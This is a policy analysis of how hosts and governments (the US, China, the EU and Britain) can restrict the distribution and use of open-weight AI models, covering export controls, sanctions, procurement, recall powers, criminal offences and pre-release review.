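Weak evidence suggests that restrictions have pushed people towards other models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Some founders told the newspaper that the suspension of Fable 5 had made open models more attractive. But the US government ordered the suspension only on 12 June, so most of the fall must have had other causes, and price is an obvious one. In Russia, the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4% in May to 38% in November, but Anthropic tightened its restrictions only in mid-November. Russian companies may have moved earlier because they feared losing access, as one founder quoted by Sostav suggested.

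These figures describe mostly legitimate users, who switch openly when they find a good substitute. Someone looking for a host that will help with a crime has a harder search, and the remaining hosts may be slow or unreliable, or may steal prompts. If no host will serve a model the size of Kimi K3, its users have to rent processors themselves. At $3 per processor per hour (again an invented figure), three servers with eight processors each cost $72 an hour, and someone has to configure them to work together. That would put off a teenager who wants abusive images or a beginner who wants to try hacking, but a professional ransomware group could treat it as a business expense.

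Skilled attackers may not use a host at all. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. Some people who lose access to a large model will run a smaller one at home instead. If the smaller model is much worse at the harmful task, the refusal has still limited what they can do.

A host can serve a model with filters and customer checks instead of refusing it. This is usually better for a popular model, because if careful hosts drop it, its legitimate customers will move to less careful hosts and help them stay in business. Refusal makes more sense for a derivative that attracts people mainly because its safeguards are gone, since a host loses few legitimate customers by turning it down.

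## Government restrictions on distribution and use

Governments can require developers, platforms and hosts to take steps that would otherwise be voluntary. They can forbid a developer from publishing a model, order a company to stop hosting it, or prosecute someone for using it. Different laws apply to publication, hosting and use, and a government's orders bind only people and companies within its jurisdiction.

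| Point of action | Typical tool | Effect on copies people already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Export licence or safety review before release | None |
| Hosting | Security requirements or liability for hosts | Can end use of the copies that hosts run |
| Dealings with the developer | Sanctions or a trade blacklist | Indirect, if companies drop the model to avoid legal trouble |
| Public procurement | Ban on use by agencies or their suppliers | Can end use by those bodies |
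| Disclosure | Duty to publish which models a company uses | Indirect, through customers and the press |
| Use or possession | Criminal offences and search powers | Direct, but for one suspect at a time |

### The American export rule of 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department created an export control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The control, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), required companies to get authorisation to send these weights to many countries. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

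A common estimate of training effort shows how high the threshold was:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would have fallen well below the threshold even if Meta had kept it closed.

The exemption for open weights followed an old principle that US export rules generally don't cover published technology. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the new control used the existing legal definition of "published". The exemption was also practical, because nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they are public, as a commentary in Tech Policy Press points out.

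That is a good reason to exempt models that are already public. It doesn't explain why the department required no licence before publication, when the developer still has the only copy. Under the rule, a US company needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a customer in China, but could publish the same model for anyone to download, including that customer, without one.

The exemption for weaker closed models made sense because there is little point in refusing foreign customers a model worse than one they can download. But it also meant that every strong open release would leave fewer closed models under the control. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to take first place on a major coding leaderboard, above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If an open model became the most powerful model overall,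 the control would cover no closed models.

By then the rule was not in use. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The US government used an unpublished letter to act against Anthropic's closed models in June 2026. The National Law Review says the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on controls meant for military-intelligence users. The legal basis is unsettled because, as Tech Policy Press notes, export controls traditionally cover items that move between countries, whereas weights behind an API usually stay on American servers. Open weights do cross borders, but once published they are normally outside the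 export rules. A similar letter could therefore stop an open release only if it arrived before the upload.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

The main constitutional objection to licensing the publication of weights is that people would need official permission before they speak. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless.

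The closest precedent is the US government's control of encryption exports in the 1990s. Exporting strong encryption software required a licence, and posting the code online counted as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

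Weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers write and read, because nobody reads billions of parameters. Free-speech law doesn't require the kind of human authorship that copyright does, so the argument against copyright in weights, that no person chose the numbers, doesn't necessarily count against calling them speech. A scientist who publishes a table of measurements didn't choose those numbers either, and in 2011 the Supreme Court treated the sale of prescription records as speech.

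Even if weights are speech, a government may be able to regulate them for what they do when somebody runs them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's function. A narrow rule against publishing models that give real help with biological weapons might survive on similar grounds, but a rule against models that express disapproved political views almost certainly wouldn't.

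The Supreme Court set out the requirements for a speech licensing system in Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, then go to court and prove that the ban is justified, and the court must rule promptly. If these rules applied to weights, an agency could not block a model simply by leaving an application unanswered. An unpublished letter with no deadline for a court decision would also be hard to defend.

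### Before publication, and at the processor

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints". Governments have recently taken or considered action at the developer's premises before release and in the supply of processors.

The developer's home government has most of the control over a model before its release. Since many of the strongest open models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more power over new releases than the American one. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports from July 2026 that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) about tighter export controls, which might limit the transfer of weights abroad. At about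 the same time, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is using the proposed controls to show that it could cut off the supply of open models, without actually doing so.

An export ban on openly published weights would be difficult to design. If a Chinese developer publishes a model on a domestic site, one user with a foreign account can copy it to Hugging Face within hours. China would have to restrict downloads inside the country as well, and even then a single leak could spread the weights widely, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A ban on publication would be more effective, but China would lose the influence that open models have brought it.

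The United States chose processors. The November 2026 rule that removed the control on weights also restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly:

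12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 processors

Splitting the processors between connected data centres doesn't avoid the limit. Exporters must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

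The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, some of which would be open, but it does almost nothing about existing ones. Kimi K3's weights fit on 18 H100s at 4 bits per parameter, far below the limit, and the rule does not target American companies that run the model for American customers.

### The American debate over Chinese models

According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios, the US Commerce Department drafted rules in summer 2025 to protect domestic supply chains from Chinese open-weight models. Advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the draft. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 and staff changes in the White House strengthened the supporters of restrictions.

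The options now included sanctions on Chinese developers, official security warnings, and an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, based on a New York Times report, also lists a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated these measures for weeks.

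Sanctions could stop American companies from paying a developer or signing contracts with it. This would greatly affect Kimi K3, because a big host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. It would matter less for a model under an MIT licence, which a host can use without contacting the developer. The main US sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption covers published weights.

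Trade blacklists are even weaker at containing open weights. The best known, the Entity List, restricts what companies may send to a listed firm but doesn't prohibit using what the firm has published. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025. Zhipu has continued to publish its GLM models, and American hosts still offer them.

Liability for hosts would directly affect existing copies, because each host would have to add safeguards, buy insurance or drop the model. Its choice would depend largely on what it was liable for. A host that had to pay when a customer used a model for a cyberattack would have a reason to filter requests. But if it was liable for any harm from a Chinese model, whatever precautions it took, dropping Chinese models would be safer for its business, and it could offer an equally capable American model without improving its filters.

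Security warnings could have a similar effect without a binding rule. The Decoder quotes OpenAI strategist Dean W. Ball, who predicted that officials would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned against scaring away the largest cloud companies, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers".

In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling or updating its software in the United States, but people who already had the software could legally keep using it. Antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates, whereas a model's weights work just as well years later. The same kind of ban would therefore take much longer to reduce the use of a model, and most people would stop only when they wanted a better one.

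Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which benefit from open models, lobbied the administration against restrictions. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X. An industry letter that month warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. A commentary in Lawfare says that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations backed the letter. The Decoder reports that an alliance for open security tools launched by Nvidia has more than 230 members, so one of these accounts may have confused the letter with the alliance.

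Both sides had money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, were planning to sell shares to the public, and had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. These interests are a reason to seek evidence from people who don't stand to gain, though they don't make either side's security arguments wrong.

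The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering those made by US companies. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so its exact scope is uncertain. If the reports are right, the government reviews closed models but exempts American open ones, even though developers can withdraw only the closed models if a problem turns up after release.

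*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over claims that it had copied American models. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. No decision is known.

These proposals were all designed to restrict models by where they come from, rather than by how likely they are to help a criminal. A ban on Chinese models would cover a small Qwen model that sorts documents, but not a version of gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards removed.

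### Procurement and disclosure

A government can most easily restrict its own use. In July, officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to run, and Zhou lists procurement bans among the ways Washington already restricts Chinese models. Such a ban affects few copies of a model, but compliance should be high because agencies have lawyers, auditors and superiors who can give them orders.

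Agencies first have to know which models they use. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused the company of copying Anthropic's technology. A model built into a contractor's product is even harder to notice.

Procurement rules can also affect private companies. A 2018 law on Huawei and some other Chinese equipment makers bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on the equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the contract. If Congress wrote a similar rule for AI models, a software company with one federal contract might have to stop using the restricted models for all its customers. The rule could influence large firms far more than the government's share of AI use would suggest. It would not affect hobbyists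 or criminals, because they don't bid for federal contracts.

The disclosure plan would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described it to Reuters as a way to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

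A disclosure duty like this would put pressure on well-known companies that worry about their reputation. It would be less effective further down the supply chain, where a company that buys a coding tool such as Cursor may not know that the tool is built on a Chinese model. If the duty covered derivatives, companies would need to trace which models theirs were derived from, and many model pages don't include that information. If it didn't cover derivatives, a company could avoid disclosure by using an American derivative of a Chinese model.

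Disclosure would help containment more if companies also had to keep a private inventory of all their models, foreign and domestic. After a security advisory, a regulator could then ask which companies had the affected version. The published list could be much shorter, because announcing that a bank runs a model with a known flaw would also help attackers.

### What a European recall could mean

The European Union has the most explicit power to act against a released model. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model, then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer binding commitments. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the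 provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power also covers providers that publish their models' weights. The Act excuses providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that many, though still well below the American threshold.

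The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent anyone in the supply chain from making it available. Recalling it means trying to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

For model weights, withdrawal fairly clearly means that the provider deletes its official pages and asks hosting platforms to remove copies. If the licence is MIT or Apache, the provider can't force platforms to remove them, though many would probably cooperate if a regulator had found a serious risk.

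Recall is much harder to apply. Returning the files achieves nothing when the sender can keep a copy. Companies and inference hosts that comply can take the model out of service, and Moonshot could use its agreements with large hosts to require this. Nobody can remotely disable the model on a private computer unless the software running it allows this, and a user can choose software that doesn't.

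However, both definitions refer to measures "aiming" at a result. If the Commission reads Article 93 the same way, a provider could comply by making a serious effort, even if many copies survive. For an open-weight model, a reasonable recall would probably include deleting the official pages, telling known hosts and business users to stop, publishing the hashes of the affected files, and offering a corrected version. The Commission could judge the provider on how quickly and thoroughly it did these things. A demand to retrieve every copy would be impossible to meet, and a court would probably find it disproportionate.

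Derivatives are another gap, because Article 93 is addressed to providers. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. So the Commission would usually have to ask the original provider to deal with versions that others had stripped of safeguards, or leave them to platforms and national authorities under the Digital Services Act.

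### Offences and investigations

Criminal law targets users. Most harmful uses of an open model, such as fraud, hacking and making abusive images of children, are crimes whatever software the offender used, so prosecutors need no special AI law. But they can usually act only after somebody has caused or attempted harm.

An offence of possession lets the authorities act earlier. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it illegal to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a prison sentence of up to five years. The word "designed" covers an add-on made for that purpose but excludes general image generators that somebody could misuse. Police who seize a computer could compare its files with a list of hashes of known illegal models, but they would need to test altered files, whose hashes would not match.

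Extending possession offences to general language models would be much harder to justify. A model without safeguards has many lawful uses, and its owner may never have asked it for anything harmful. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics warned that people could go to prison for downloading DeepSeek. Congress has not passed the bill. Enforcing such a law against home users would mean investigating huge numbers of people, nearly all of them harmless.

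Investigators can do more once they have a suspect. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence agencies and some police forces obtain a warrant for "equipment interference", in effect permission to hack a device. With a warrant, they could find out which model a suspect runs and what they have asked it, even if no company was involved. The warrant is for obtaining information, so it isn't a general power to delete models from people's computers.

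The same Act allows ministers to order telecommunications operators to maintain the technical ability to comply with warrants. The definition of an operator is broad and might include some inference hosts. If so, a host that normally stores no prompts could have to maintain the ability to record a particular customer's future prompts and hand them over. Such an order could drive away customers with good reasons for privacy, such as law firms.

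Unlike almost every other measure, these powers can affect determined misusers who have private copies. But investigators have to suspect someone first, and a person who runs a model offline gives them few clues. Police are more likely to notice an attempt to buy a dangerous chemical or a stolen password than the earlier conversation with the model.

### When to block a release

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by stopping a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. Supporters argue that review must come before publication because publication is irreversible. Tse and colleagues already advise developers to suspend the release of a model in their red zone, and a ban would require this of developers who would not follow the advice voluntarily.

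Opponents reply that a ban also has serious drawbacks and may achieve little. A commentary in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of their users, which would destroy open access, probably stifle American innovation, and do little about misuse at home or abroad. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its systems. If only one country blocks a release, developers elsewhere can still publish similar models.

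In 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and benefits of open weights and compare it with set thresholds before changing its approach. Some opponents of restrictions would go further and demand extraordinary evidence before the government blocks any release. The right standard of evidence depends partly on how accurate the safety review is.

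Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of which are dangerous (all the numbers are invented). A cautious review blocks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

dangerous models blocked = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

harmless models blocked = 98 × 0.10 = 9.8

About 84% of the blocked models are harmless, which supports the demand for stronger evidence. A stricter standard of proof might reduce wrongful blocks to 1% of harmless models but catch only 60% of dangerous ones. The review would then block about one harmless model instead of ten, but it would let through an average of 0.8 dangerous models instead of 0.2.

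The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily the government can correct them. If it blocks a harmless model, it can allow the release a month later, after a second test, but it can't take back a dangerous model once it has been released. This favours a fairly low standard for a short delay and a much higher one for a permanent ban. The safeguards from Freedman would fit this arrangement because they would require the agency to go to court soon to extend the delay.

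The review should also compare the model with what people can already download. If several open models already have the same dangerous ability, blocking another one mostly harms its developer. The case for a block is strongest when the new model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. Governments may have warning of this, because closed models usually develop such abilities first. In May 2026, evaluators at the US standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models. In July they found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, officials may therefore have around half a year to agree on a test and a threshold before an open model has it too.

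Governments also have options between a ban and no rules. Another commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. For an open model, those risks would have to include ones that appear after somebody fine-tunes it.
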